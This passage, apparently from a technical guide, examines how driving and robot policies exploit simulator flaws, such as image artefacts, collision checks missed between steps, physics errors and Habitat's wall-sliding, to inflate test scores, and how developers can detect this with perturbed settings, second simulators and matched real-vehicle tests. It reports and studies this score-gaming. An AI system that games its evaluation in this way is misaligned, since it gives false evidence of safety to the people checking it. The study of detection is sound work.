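where S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. At a ratio of 3, each feature carries one bit, so 700 of them would carry 700 bits, roughly the limit that Goff and colleagues set. An uncompressed colour image of only 256 by 128 pixels takes about 786,000 bits.

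Because the first network can pass on so little information, it has to keep what its own training rewards, such as lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, and discard most fine detail. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but cannot rule it out, because 7 bits are enough to distinguish the 81 possible displacements of up to 4 metres either way in steps of 10 centimetres. The paper doesn't compare policies with and without the limit, so how much it helped is unknown.

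The researchers then tested three policies in MetaDrive, a simulator with computer-drawn scenes. One policy had learned only from recordings, one had learned in the redrawn video, and one had learned in the researchers' second simulator, a learned world model.

| | Recordings alone | Redrawn video | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled into its lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
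| Average error on recorded driving | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy with the smallest error on recorded driving was by far the worst at steering. MetaDrive's images also lack the artefacts of redrawn video, so the second policy's perfect result is good evidence that it didn't depend entirely on them to steer. However, the 44 tests cover only lane keeping and lane changes, not collision avoidance.

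Over about two months, 500 openpilot users made 47,047 trips on real roads with the policy trained on redrawn video and 40,026 with the one trained in the world model. The first policy steered for 27.6% of the time and 48.1% of the distance, and the second for 29.9% of the time and 52.5% of the distance. Goff and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the policies give useful assistance, which is reasonable, since people would probably switch off a system that constantly steered badly.

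Time engaged does not measure safety. The driver supervises the system, chooses where to use it, and takes over when it makes a mistake, so an error that would have caused a crash may only slightly reduce the time engaged. If a policy made one dangerous error in every 10,000 trips, 40,026 trips would contain about four, too few to noticeably change the percentage of time engaged. The policy also controlled only the steering, while a conventional system kept the distance to the car ahead. A safety comparison would need the number of times drivers had to intervene, the reasons, and the crashes and near misses per kilometre on similar roads.

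### Simulators that have learned to predict

Policies exploited learned simulators before anyone used such simulators for openpilot. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in a version of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They then evolved a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. Some controllers moved in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

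With very little randomness in the learned simulator's predictions, a controller survived for about 2,090 of a possible 2,100 time steps in the simulator. In the actual game it lasted about 190, slightly less than a player who moved at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the predictions more random, which worked like domain randomisation, the simulated score fell to about 920 and the score in the actual game rose to about 1,090.

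Driving world models generate camera video one image at a time, using the last few images and the car's next position. Each generated image becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors can build up. A conventional simulator can calculate whether two objects touch from its list of their positions. A world model that outputs only video has no such list, so a person or another network has to judge from the images whether a collision happened.

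World models may also simulate only part of a manoeuvre. Goff and colleagues set theirs to move the car half a metre to one side over 25 steps, or five seconds, and used a separate network to measure how far the car in the video moved. Across 1,500 runs, the average movement was in the right direction but fell short of half a metre. If a policy drifted out of its lane, the video would therefore show a milder drift than the policy caused. The design may contribute to this, because the model also receives images from later in the recording and generates video that leads up to them. This helps teach a policy to recover, but in a safety test the video could show the car recovering when the policy had failed to correct its course.

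Driving world models can remove hazards from a scene. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two published models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes. Each model received an image from shortly before the impact and the path the camera car took. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. In the videos without a collision, the generated car most often left its commanded path, for example by stopping in time. In others, the car ahead matched its speed so that the gap never closed, the scene froze, or the other vehicle faded from view.

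The paper attributes this to the training data. Crashes are rare in driving recordings, and when something dangerous happens, the driver nearly always avoids a crash. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict safe outcomes for dangerous situations. Realistic images don't prevent this error. The theorem on imperfect simulators also shows that a model can predict most situations accurately and still rank the worse of two policies higher.

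Adding crash videos to the training data helped a great deal. The paper's own model generated the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. It generated false collisions in 8% of harmless clips from the same crash collection, but in no more than 1% of clips from ordinary driving. The test crashes were different clips from the same collection as the training videos, so the model might do worse on other footage.

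The researchers also drove a real van slowly towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart six times, and used the models' predictions to choose between braking and driving on. At the 30 decision points after the dummy had started to cross, Vista's predictions led to braking 30% of the time and the new model's led to braking every time. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model's predictions led to braking too early at 3 of 30 points. These drives cannot show how often the new model would miss a real pedestrian, but they test predictions against events outside the data set.

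*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) took its examples of dangerous driving from the CARLA simulator. It added about 88,000 simulated clips to some 4 million real ones, and in some of the simulated clips the car steered and changed speed at random. On ordinary manoeuvres, the difference between the commanded path and the path in the generated video was 0.86 for ReSim and 1.89 for Vista, on the paper's scale. Real video scored 0.58, so some of ReSim's difference comes from the measuring method.

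People who compared videos of dangerous manoeuvres from several models preferred ReSim's for both realism and how well they followed the path. This shows that ReSim is better than its rivals, but it doesn't measure how often ReSim generates the right consequence. There is even less evidence on closed-loop driving, only example runs from two starting scenes. In a more practical test, ReSim chose between two policies in 300 scenes where only one of them succeeded. Its choices scored 74 out of 100, compared with about 47 for either policy alone and 94 for perfect choices.

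XPeng's world model, *X-World 1.6*, can take the buildings and roadside of a real place from scans or recordings and keep them fixed while the traffic changes. The network fills gaps in the scans with invented detail. Annotators mark faults in the generated video, and automated benchmarks compare versions for consistency over time and across seven cameras. These checks are sensible, but a video can be consistent across all seven cameras and still show a car stopping when it should have crashed.

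Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, presented a world model in 2026 that generates laser-scanner readings as well as camera images. Its demonstrations included events that Waymo's cars would hardly ever meet, such as a tornado. Demonstrations like these show that a simulator can depict a rare event. Using the simulator as evidence of safety also requires measuring whether the event unfolds correctly when the car does something unwise.

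### What to ask the developer to run

The first request is for tests of the same scenes with different traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests its planner under log replay, among IDM cars and among SMART cars, which is a good minimum. A policy trained in simulation should face at least one traffic model that it didn't encounter in training. The tests should also include aggressive drivers, because Hagedorn and colleagues always selected SMART's most probable movement, which left out most unusual driving.

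The developer should report collisions separately from the overall score and run a second planner in the same traffic for comparison. If both planners collide more often in the new traffic, it may be harder. If only the tested policy does, it probably depends on the old traffic. The developer should also check how pedestrians and cyclists move. In the simulator that Distelzweig and colleagues used, pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements even when all the cars react.

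Testing whether a policy relies on image artefacts takes a little more preparation. Human drivers wander within their lanes, so recordings contain real images from half a metre left of the centre. The developer can redraw such an image as it would look from the centre of the lane. The simulated car then needs no correction, but the image has the artefacts of a half-metre shift. A policy that finds its position from the road will drive straight on, while one that relies on the artefacts will steer. Repeating this with many images and with shifts in both directions would show whether the policy responds to the artefacts consistently or just steers erratically when images look unusual.

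Another option is to run the policy with images from a different source, as comma.ai did with MetaDrive, though that source can have its own weaknesses. *LaWanle* (2026) excludes CARLA's benchmarks from its comparison because their game-engine images and small number of scripted scenes let policies overfit to the simulator.

The most revealing test of a learned world model is to command something dangerous. The developer takes scenes with a stopped car or a crossing pedestrian, orders the simulated car to drive straight on, and counts how often the video shows the collision. Sideways commands, such as driving off the road, test whether the model carries out the whole manoeuvre. A simulator that tracks objects explicitly should pass easily. *LaWanle* cites scripted encounters with stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicles in which two well-known policies collided in 89% and 93% of runs, so the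 simulator used in those encounters could register a crash.

The result can be used to correct a collision count. Let p be the true collision rate, r the share of real collisions that the simulator shows, and f the share of harmless runs in which it invents one. The test will then report a rate of

r·p + f·(1 − p).

If f is zero, the 4 collisions in the invented test report would represent about 33 collisions when r is 0.12, as for GEM half a second before impact, and about 5 when r is 0.86. The developer has to measure r on scenes like those in the test, because dashcam crashes may be easier or harder to predict than a policy's own mistakes.

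Estimating f takes many more runs. If f were 1%, the simulator would produce about 100 false collisions in 10,000 harmless runs, making the 4 collisions that the report is about hard to pick out. Finding no false collisions in 100 harmless clips is not enough to rule out a rate that high, since a simulator with a 3% rate would still pass that test about once in 20 attempts.

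## Changing the simulator to see whether the score survives

If a policy's score comes from a simulator error, changing the error should change the score. A developer can look for exploits without a real vehicle by altering the simulator and rerunning the policy. The easiest checks need only the logs and videos of earlier runs, while the hardest needs a second simulator.

### How much the score changes by itself

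The developer should first rerun some scenarios unchanged, because many simulators give different results for identical runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians differed by centimetres between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions. Likely causes include parallel calculations that finish in a varying order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still lists the problem for commonly used simulators.

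In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a policy whose own randomness they had ruled out. In 40 scenarios, the number of offences varied from run to run. At one junction, the tested car sometimes passed safely, sometimes hit a red car and sometimes got stuck facing it. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all 200 of its scenarios, though with a different policy and easier traffic. The study used an old version of CARLA, and the simulator's developers say later releases are more repeatable.

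Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found tests that both passed and failed when repeated in all five of the setups they tried. For the most affected requirement in each setup, the share of such tests ranged from 1 to 74%. With the driving system Pylot in CARLA, 19 of 1,000 tests failed one requirement when each was run once, and 66 failed it at least once when each was run ten times.

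This variation makes the results of individual scenarios misleading, although it doesn't bias the collision rate. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 scenarios in the invented test report each end in a collision one time in ten. A single pass through all 10,000 gives about 4 collisions, which is the correct average. If the developer then adjusts the policy and reruns only the 4 scenarios that failed, all 4 will probably pass, even if the adjustment did nothing. Another pass through all 10,000 would again give about 4 collisions, mostly in different scenarios.

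Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes. Ten runs are enough to reveal frequent variation but not rare collisions. A scenario that ends in a collision 5% of the time has a 60% chance of producing none in ten runs. Perfectly repeatable results can also be inaccurate, since a simulator can produce the same error every time.

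### Watching runs and checking them against physical limits

At 20 seconds a run, one person can watch the 100 best-scoring runs and the 100 with the smallest clearance in just over an hour. Suspicious signs include a car that trembles, a car that passes through an object, and other drivers who always brake hard to make room.

One of the CARLA scenarios shows why the runs with the smallest clearance are worth watching. The tested car drove through a street barrier in all ten runs, but CARLA recorded between zero and five collisions in each. A run with no recorded collision would have counted as a pass. Osikowicz and colleagues found the fault by replaying the scenarios whose results varied most, which is another good way to choose which runs to watch.

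A run can look strange without being an exploit. The video may draw an object in the wrong place while the physics is correct, or the policy may be responding sensibly to a badly chosen score. The logged positions will reveal a drawing error. Watching also misses any exploit that looks like normal driving. Two of the researchers in Amini and colleagues' study watched ten reruns of each of 40 unstable tests. They saw something physically impossible in only one test, where the streets vanished and left the car off the ground. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning around. The remaining 28 looked like ordinary variations in driving.

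A short program can check every run for movements that no real car could make. One limit is the tyres' grip, which on a dry, level road allows a total acceleration of about 8.8 metres per second squared. The car's energy also has a limit. If a car of mass m speeds up from v₁ to v₂ in time t, then

½m(v₂² − v₁²) ≤ P·t + m·g·d

where P is the engine's maximum power and d is the height the car has dropped. A 1,500-kilogram car with a 100-kilowatt motor needs at least 1.7 seconds to go from 20 to 25 metres per second on the level. A simulated car that does it in one second has gained energy from somewhere else.

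Rounding in the logs can cause false flags. Storing positions to the nearest centimetre twenty times a second can produce an apparent acceleration of 8 metres per second squared from rounding alone. Logging speeds or averaging over several steps works better. Real collisions also cause large accelerations, so the program should treat them separately. This check would have caught the early Tartu policies and the J-turn at 4.9 g. It would miss a policy that brakes at 8.8 metres per second squared on a road that the simulator wrongly treats as dry, and anything involving traffic or images.

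### Halving the time step

The developer halves the time step, which is the interval at which the simulator calculates the physics, and replays the recorded steering, throttle and brake commands, holding each one for the same simulated time as before. Numerical errors shrink as the time step gets shorter, so a manoeuvre that works only with long steps depends on those errors.

In Fiedler's example of an accelerating object, one-second steps leave the object 50 metres short of the true distance, half-second steps 25 and quarter-second steps 12.5. Each halving of the step halves the error, so the difference between two runs is a good estimate of the error left in the finer one. For the twitching weight on a spring, halving the step from 0.01 to 0.005 seconds cuts the energy growth over one second from about 50-fold to 7-fold, a change large enough to indicate an exploit of the numerical method.

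Checking for collisions more often also exposes some that the original test missed. If the corner of one car overlaps another car for 0.04 seconds, checking every 0.05 seconds instead of every 0.1 raises the chance of detection from 40% to 80%. Out of ten such contacts, the original test would record about four and the new test about eight.

Some settings can make the check useless. For example, halving only CARLA's main time step barely changes the physics, so the developer also has to shorten the physics steps within it.

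The results can also differ for reasons other than an exploit. During a replay the policy can't correct small deviations, and a heading error of half a degree puts a car almost 90 centimetres off its path after 100 metres. The replay should therefore cover only the few seconds around a suspicious manoeuvre. In a second version of the check, the policy drives again, with the same interval between its decisions as before. Halving the simulator's step length may also make objects harder or softer if the contact forces are tuned to a particular step length.

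Shorter time steps make the calculated path more precise, but they cannot correct a wrong equation. In a kinematic bicycle model with no grip limit, the car can still take a corner faster than real tires would allow.

### Varying friction, mass, delay and sensor noise

The developer next checks whether the policy depends on the simulator's exact values by varying them within limits measured on the real vehicle and its roads, then rerunning all the scenarios.

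A policy will normally collide more often on a slippery road and slightly less often on one with better grip. Suppose the policy in the test report collides 4 times with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but 90 times at 0.8 and 60 times at 1.0. Better grip should not make driving harder, so this policy has probably adapted to the value of 0.9. If collisions increase only on the slippery road, a comparison policy that never trained in the simulator can show whether the task is simply harder, as it can with unfamiliar traffic. The reason hardly matters for the safety claim, because the real car will drive on roads with both more and less grip.

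Changing a simulator's settings can also introduce new errors. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) warn in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* that very low masses can make the equations numerically unstable. They also suggest varying something visible, such as an object's size, to confirm that new values take effect. That check is sensible, given that rain in CARLA made so little difference to the J-turn.

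The settings should vary together as well as separately. Five settings with three values each give 243 combinations, so a 10,000-scenario test would need about 2.4 million runs to cover them all, and the developer will have to draw combinations at random. Most randomisation methods draw each setting independently, according to Muratore and colleagues. But in real rain, the road gets slippery as the camera image gets worse, and independent draws will seldom combine a very slippery road with a very poor image.

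### Why randomised training does not replace the checks

Randomising the simulator during training helps, but it does not replace these checks. In the experiments with the tilting plate and the pole, controllers trained with randomisation mostly worked on real machines, while those trained without it almost always failed. But randomisation covers only errors that somebody thought to vary. Varying friction between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, does not fix a collision detector that misses glancing contacts or simulated drivers who react instantly, so the policy can rely on both in every randomised run.

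Varying the simulator's settings during training weakens a later test that varies the same settings. If the policy trained with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 0.9, testing it over that range mostly repeats the training. The developer should then vary something that stayed fixed during training, such as the steering delay or the way the tyres lose grip.

In 1997 Jakobi, who had earlier tested noise levels on the Khepera robot, proposed a more radical kind of randomisation. His minimal simulations modelled only the few features that the desired behaviour needed, with some variation, and made everything else so unreliable from one trial to the next that evolution could not use it. Muratore and colleagues quote his hypothesis that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" such simulations are, as long as the controllers work reliably in them.

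Jakobi tried this on two real robots. One, a Khepera, drove down a corridor past a lamp and had to remember which side the lamp was on so that it could turn that way at the next junction. The other hung from a gantry at the University of Sussex and had to tell a triangle from a square by camera and move towards the triangle. He reported that controllers which succeeded reliably in his crude simulations were also very robust on the real robots.

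This method would suit image flaws in driving simulators. If redrawn video contained the artefacts of a random sideways shift, regardless of the car's actual position, a policy could no longer use them to tell which way to steer. Tyre grip is less suitable, because a policy has to rely on it to brake. The method also shares the main weakness of ordinary randomisation, because someone has to decide in advance which features the simulator models badly.

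### Running the policy in a second simulator

A second simulator can reveal errors in the first that nobody thought to vary, because other programmers wrote it and made different mistakes. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) describes how Eaton and colleagues evolved controllers for the humanoid Nao robot in one simulator, then ran the successful ones in another to remove those that exploited unrealistic situations. The remaining controllers did better on the real robot, after a person had corrected a problem with its balance.

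Driving simulators can give different results even for very simple scenes. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The scene was a straight road with one car and one pedestrian. A search program found 400 dangerous situations in each simulator, and the researchers then ran them in the other.

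| Where the search took place | Result there | Same result in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 failures | 78 |
| PreScan | 171 passes | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 failures | 212 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 164 passes | 164 |

The simulators agreed on 94% of the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC but on only 53% of those found in PreScan. An agreement rate therefore depends on the scenarios as much as on the simulators. The search may explain part of the difference, since it selects scenarios that look dangerous in one simulator, even if they look dangerous only because of an error. The 38 scenarios that passed in PreScan but failed in Pro-SiVIC matter most for a safety claim, because the PreScan results could give false confidence.

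Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. When they searched in one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures held up across simulators, compared with 70% when they searched in two at once and favoured roads on which the two simulators' results agreed. The gain depended heavily on the combination, with success rates from 25 to 99%.

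These studies aim to remove false alarms, so their methods can be wrong for supporting a safety claim. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) combined the BeamNG and Udacity simulators by multiplying their failure probabilities. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone in four of six cases, although the reference was a third simulator, modelled on a 1:16-scale car. If one simulator gives zero, the product is zero even when the other gives 100%. Someone checking for false confidence should use the higher figure and find out why the two differ.

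It is also hard to keep the second simulator new to the policy. One of the lane-keeping systems in the 2025 study failed consistently in all three simulators at first, so the researchers retrained it on images from all of them. That was reasonable for comparing simulators, but it would spoil a check for exploits because the policy could then adapt to each simulator's errors.

If a policy scores much lower in the second simulator, it may have been exploiting a flaw in the first, especially if a comparison policy's score doesn't fall as much. But unfamiliar images, a different steering response or stricter traffic rules could also lower the score, as the Tartu policies' red-light violations in CARLA showed. The developer should look at the individual failures before concluding that the policy exploited the first simulator.

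### Learning where a simulator is reliable

A few real trials can show which simulated results to trust. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux suspected that the best controllers in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator models badly. Their transferability approach therefore scores each controller on its performance in simulation and on how closely a real robot's behaviour would probably match the simulation. They run a few controllers on the real robot, measure how far each one's behaviour differs from the simulation, and fit a statistical model that predicts this difference for the rest. They then search for controllers that do well on both scores, running occasional real trials to improve the predictions.

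In experiments published in 2013, a small wheeled e-puck robot had to navigate and a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints had to walk. For both robots, the experiments produced controllers that performed well and transferred well from simulation to the real robot after only about ten real trials. Collins and colleagues object that such methods succeed by confining the simulator to what it can already predict accurately. The objection is serious for driving, because a developer cannot leave out emergency braking just because the simulator handles it badly.

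Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea in *SimFusion*, with a detailed simulator in place of the real robot. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator, then trained a program to predict when the two would agree. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a driving system that the University of Tartu uses on a real car, and on 62.3% for FrenetiX, a path planner. The paper's text describes most disagreements as failures that the simple simulator missed, but the percentages in a footnote imply the opposite.

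The researchers reran some of the passes from the simple simulator in the detailed one. In an emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the sampled passes became failures, meaning the car came within a metre of a pedestrian while still moving. The figure was 16% for FrenetiX. The program had predicted that the two simulators would agree in all these cases. The cases came from a search for dangerous scenarios, so the share of passes that become failures would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

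The simple simulator was almost useless for testing one manoeuvre, in which another car cuts in front of Autoware Mini. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failure that could be reproduced in CARLA, while six searches in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. The simple simulator gives the driving system the exact position of every obstacle, whereas in CARLA the system has to detect obstacles with a simulated laser scanner.

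### Searching for exploits on purpose

All these checks cover only the exploits that one policy learned. A developer can look for others by training a throwaway policy solely to maximise its score. This policy should receive no examples of human driving and no penalty for discomfort, since both could keep it away from strange but high-scoring behaviour. Muratore and colleagues mention that agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek learned to exploit the physics engine without being encouraged to do so.

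The developer then compares the result with what is physically possible. If the throwaway policy takes a curve with a 20-metre radius at 65 km/h, too fast for ordinary tyres, the simulator has a flaw. The developer repairs it, trains a new throwaway policy from scratch and repeats the search. Sims and Cheney went through much the same cycle, but they were trying to evolve good creatures and found the exploits by accident.

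After each repair, the developer also reruns the policy meant for the road. If the score falls, the policy had been relying on the error. If the score stays the same, the repair removed an exploit that the policy had not learned but might have learned with more training.

A search that finds nothing may have been too weak. To measure its strength, the developer can plant errors in the simulator, such as a type of barrier that registers no collisions, and count how many the throwaway policies exploit. If they exploit only 6 of 10, finding no other exploits is weak evidence that the simulator has no other errors. The method also depends on a person recognising an exploit, which is hard when a policy that brakes a little too late looks like a skilled driver. It also misses errors that make the simulator too harsh, because policies can't exploit them.

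### Which check finds which exploit

| Exploit | Watching runs | Physical limits | Halved time step | Varied settings | Second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from integration errors | Often | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Usually |
| Glancing contact between two checks | Sometimes | No | Yes | Rarely | If it checks more often |
| Cornering beyond the tyres' grip | Sometimes | Yes | No | If the model includes friction | If it limits grip |
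| Braking timed to one exact friction value | No | No | No | Yes | If its friction differs |
| Forcing simulated drivers to yield | Sometimes | If they brake impossibly hard | No | If driver behaviour varies | If its drivers differ |
| Steering by image artefacts | No | No | No | Sometimes | If its images lack them |
| Plausible error in every simulator | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row describes the most serious limit on testing without a vehicle. Simulators by different makers can share components. Udacity uses NVIDIA's PhysX engine, as Biagiola and colleagues note, and so did CARLA for years. If two simulators each miss one real failure in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if half of each simulator's misses come from a shared component, both will miss at least one in twenty.

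Even different physics engines can all get the same task wrong. Collins and colleagues told a real robot arm to turn one joint by 100 degrees and gave the same task to simulated arms in several engines, 20 times each. Only the real arm appeared to reach exactly 100 degrees. All the simulations used the manufacturer's description of the arm and the same simple controller, so those may be the cause rather than the engines. Either way, comparing the simulated arms with one another could not have shown that the real one would reach its target.

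## Comparing simulated tests with the same tests on a real vehicle

A matched test runs the same scenario with the same policy in simulation and on a real vehicle. It can reveal errors that every simulator shares, because the real vehicle does not depend on a model of tyres, traffic or cameras. Matched tests are slow and expensive, so a developer can run only a few, and the choice of scenarios largely determines what the developer can learn.

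### Choosing and running the tests

The real vehicle has to run the same version of the policy that produced the simulated result, with the same settings and preferably on the same kind of computer, because a slower computer lengthens the delay between sensing and braking. If the team retrains the policy between the simulated and real runs, the retraining could cause a difference in the results.

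The scenarios should include both simulated passes and simulated failures. Engineers repeat failures to learn whether a defect is real, but those repeats can reveal only false alarms. They must also repeat passes to find failures that the simulator missed. Repeating a random sample of passes lets them estimate how often a simulated pass is wrong. Passes with a small clearance will probably expose errors sooner, but they overstate the error rate for passes in general, so the developer should report them separately.

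On a test track, developers can run dangerous scenarios with soft dummies in place of people. Alternatively, they can take the log of a road drive in which the policy controlled the car, rebuild the road and traffic in the simulator, and let the policy drive there again. A human driver's log can't be used because it doesn't show what the policy would have done. Road logs contain ordinary situations in realistic proportions but very few near-collisions.

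A track test never goes exactly to plan. If the dummy starts half a second late, the real scenario no longer matches the simulated one. The developer should therefore record the actual positions and times on the track, enter them into the simulator, and rerun the simulation.

Each scenario also needs several runs on both sides. Suppose a scenario ends in a collision with probability p, and the simulator reproduces this perfectly. One simulated run and one real run will still disagree with probability

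2p(1 − p),

which is 18% when p is 0.1 and 50% when p is 0.5. A single disagreement therefore proves little about the simulator.

The developer should decide before the first run what counts as a failure, apply the same rule to the simulated and real tests, and compare the trajectories as well as the pass/fail results. If the simulated car clears a pedestrian by two metres and the real one by ten centimetres, both may pass, but the error of 1.9 metres is visible only in the trajectories. Near the pass/fail threshold, a difference of a few centimetres can turn a pass into a failure even though the simulator is accurate.

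### The table of verdicts

| | Real pass | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | a: correct pass | b: false confidence |
| Simulated failure | c: false alarm | d: correct failure |

Each letter is the number of matched tests in that cell. The false-confidence rate, b/(a + b), is the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. The false-alarm rate, c/(c + d), is the share of simulated failures that pass in reality. The overall agreement rate, (a + d) divided by all the tests, does not distinguish between these two kinds of error. If 95 of 100 matched tests agree, the other five could all be harmless false alarms or all be missed collisions.

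If a developer repeats 100 randomly chosen simulated passes on a real vehicle and all of them pass, the result is still just compatible with a false confidence rate of 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, as with the search for invented collisions in a learned world model. In general, n matched passes without a real failure rule out only rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

In the invented test report, the policy passed 9,996 of 10,000 simulated scenarios. A false-confidence rate of 3% would mean about 300 collisions beyond the 4 in the report. The developer reported a collision rate of 0.04%, and ruling out a false-confidence rate above that would take about 7,500 matched passes without a failure. Statistical methods that combine simulated and real results can reduce this number, but they also need matched tests.

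### Robots that learned to slide along walls

The clearest measurement of how a simulator exploit affects test results comes from an indoor robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested nine navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, and on a LoCoBot, a wheeled robot 61 centimetres tall. The robot was given the distance and direction to a point and had to drive there and stop within 20 centimetres of it. Each policy had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million simulated steps. The policies differed in their cameras and in the simulator settings used for training.

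One of these settings was sliding, which makes a simulated robot that drives into a wall move along it instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes steering smoother for human players. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches something.

Sliding also distorted the main score, which for each run was

S × ℓ* / max(ℓ, ℓ*),

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓ* is the length of the shortest route, and ℓ is the length of the robot's own route. A robot that travels 8 metres when 6 would have been enough scores 0.75. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from its start to its end. When a robot slid round an obstacle, this line could pass through the obstacle, so the recorded route was shorter than any route a real robot could take. If sliding took 1.5 metres off the recorded length in this example, the score would rise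 to 0.92. Training favoured policies that used the shortcut.

For the matched tests, the researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts, and scanned each layout to build a simulated copy. Every policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute. Deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the simulated surfaces lowered the correlation between simulated and real results by 23%, so the copies had to be accurate.

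Kadian and colleagues used this correlation to measure predictive validity, which is how well simulated results forecast real results for the same policies or scenarios. For policy i, let xᵢ be its simulated score and yᵢ its real score, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages over all nine. The correlation is

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the nine points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the simulated and real scores have no linear relationship. The researchers also counted how many of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in simulation and reality. They then tested the simulator with sliding on and off, using eleven levels of random movement noise for each. The best combination had no noise and sliding switched off, so it differed from the original settings only in the sliding.

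| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for route score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Rank reversals by route score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

When sliding was enabled, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The task was so easy in the simulator that success rates there could no longer be used to tell good policies from bad ones.

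In one especially large reversal, a policy with a colour camera had a route score of 0.50 in simulation and 0.33 on the real robot, while a policy that estimated depth from the colour image had 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 on the robot. With sliding off, the simulator ranked the two policies in the same order as the real robot did. Neither policy had trained with sliding, so this reversal came from a lenient test and not from a learned exploit.

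Switching off sliding lowered the scores of the three policies trained with it by an average of 0.20 in the copied room, compared with 0.13 for the other six. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the losses were 0.27 and 0.17. The larger losses would be expected if the three had learned to rely on sliding. On the real robot, however, the three averaged 0.61 and the other six 0.55, although Kadian and colleagues write that such policies "fail disastrously" in the real world. The three had also trained without movement noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding, but they had evidently learned a good deal besides the exploit.

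The improvement from 0.18 to 0.844 is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies on which they report the result, and they did not test the choice on new policies. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.844 is also compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.97, by the usual approximation.

Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real collision rates would not be enough for a safety claim. Suppose three driving policies collide 1, 2 and 3 times per 1,000 simulated scenarios, and 10, 20 and 30 times per 1,000 real ones. The correlation is exactly 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, but it understates every policy's collision rate by a factor of ten.

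Five years after the sliding exploit was published, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that Habitat still switches sliding on by default. Most of the published navigation code they examined switched it off, but the code for FGPrompt, a system with excellent reported results, left it on. FGPrompt steers a robot to the place shown in a photograph. Monaci and colleagues retrained FGPrompt's design, and the same trained policy succeeded in 83.6% of simulated runs with sliding on and 54.6% with it off. Many of the failures with sliding off came from getting stuck far from the goal.

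They also trained the design with sliding off from the start, and it reached only 31.7%. The policy trained in the unrealistic simulator therefore did better even in the more realistic one. The researchers suggest that a policy that keeps getting stuck early in training seldom sees the goal and so learns little about recognising it. Further training with sliding off raised the first policy to 65.7%. An unrealistic setting can thus help in training and still make a test result worthless, and a developer who knows this can switch it off before testing.

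These results come from a slow robot in a room without traffic. Its runs could include up to 40 collisions, while a car's test should end at the first, so a car could not gain from sliding in the same way. The method still applies to cars, and so does the finding that a single default setting can change which policy looks best. A developer with nine versions of a driving policy could run them through the same scenarios in simulation and on a track, then count how many pairs of versions switch order.

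### From a simulated junction to a test track

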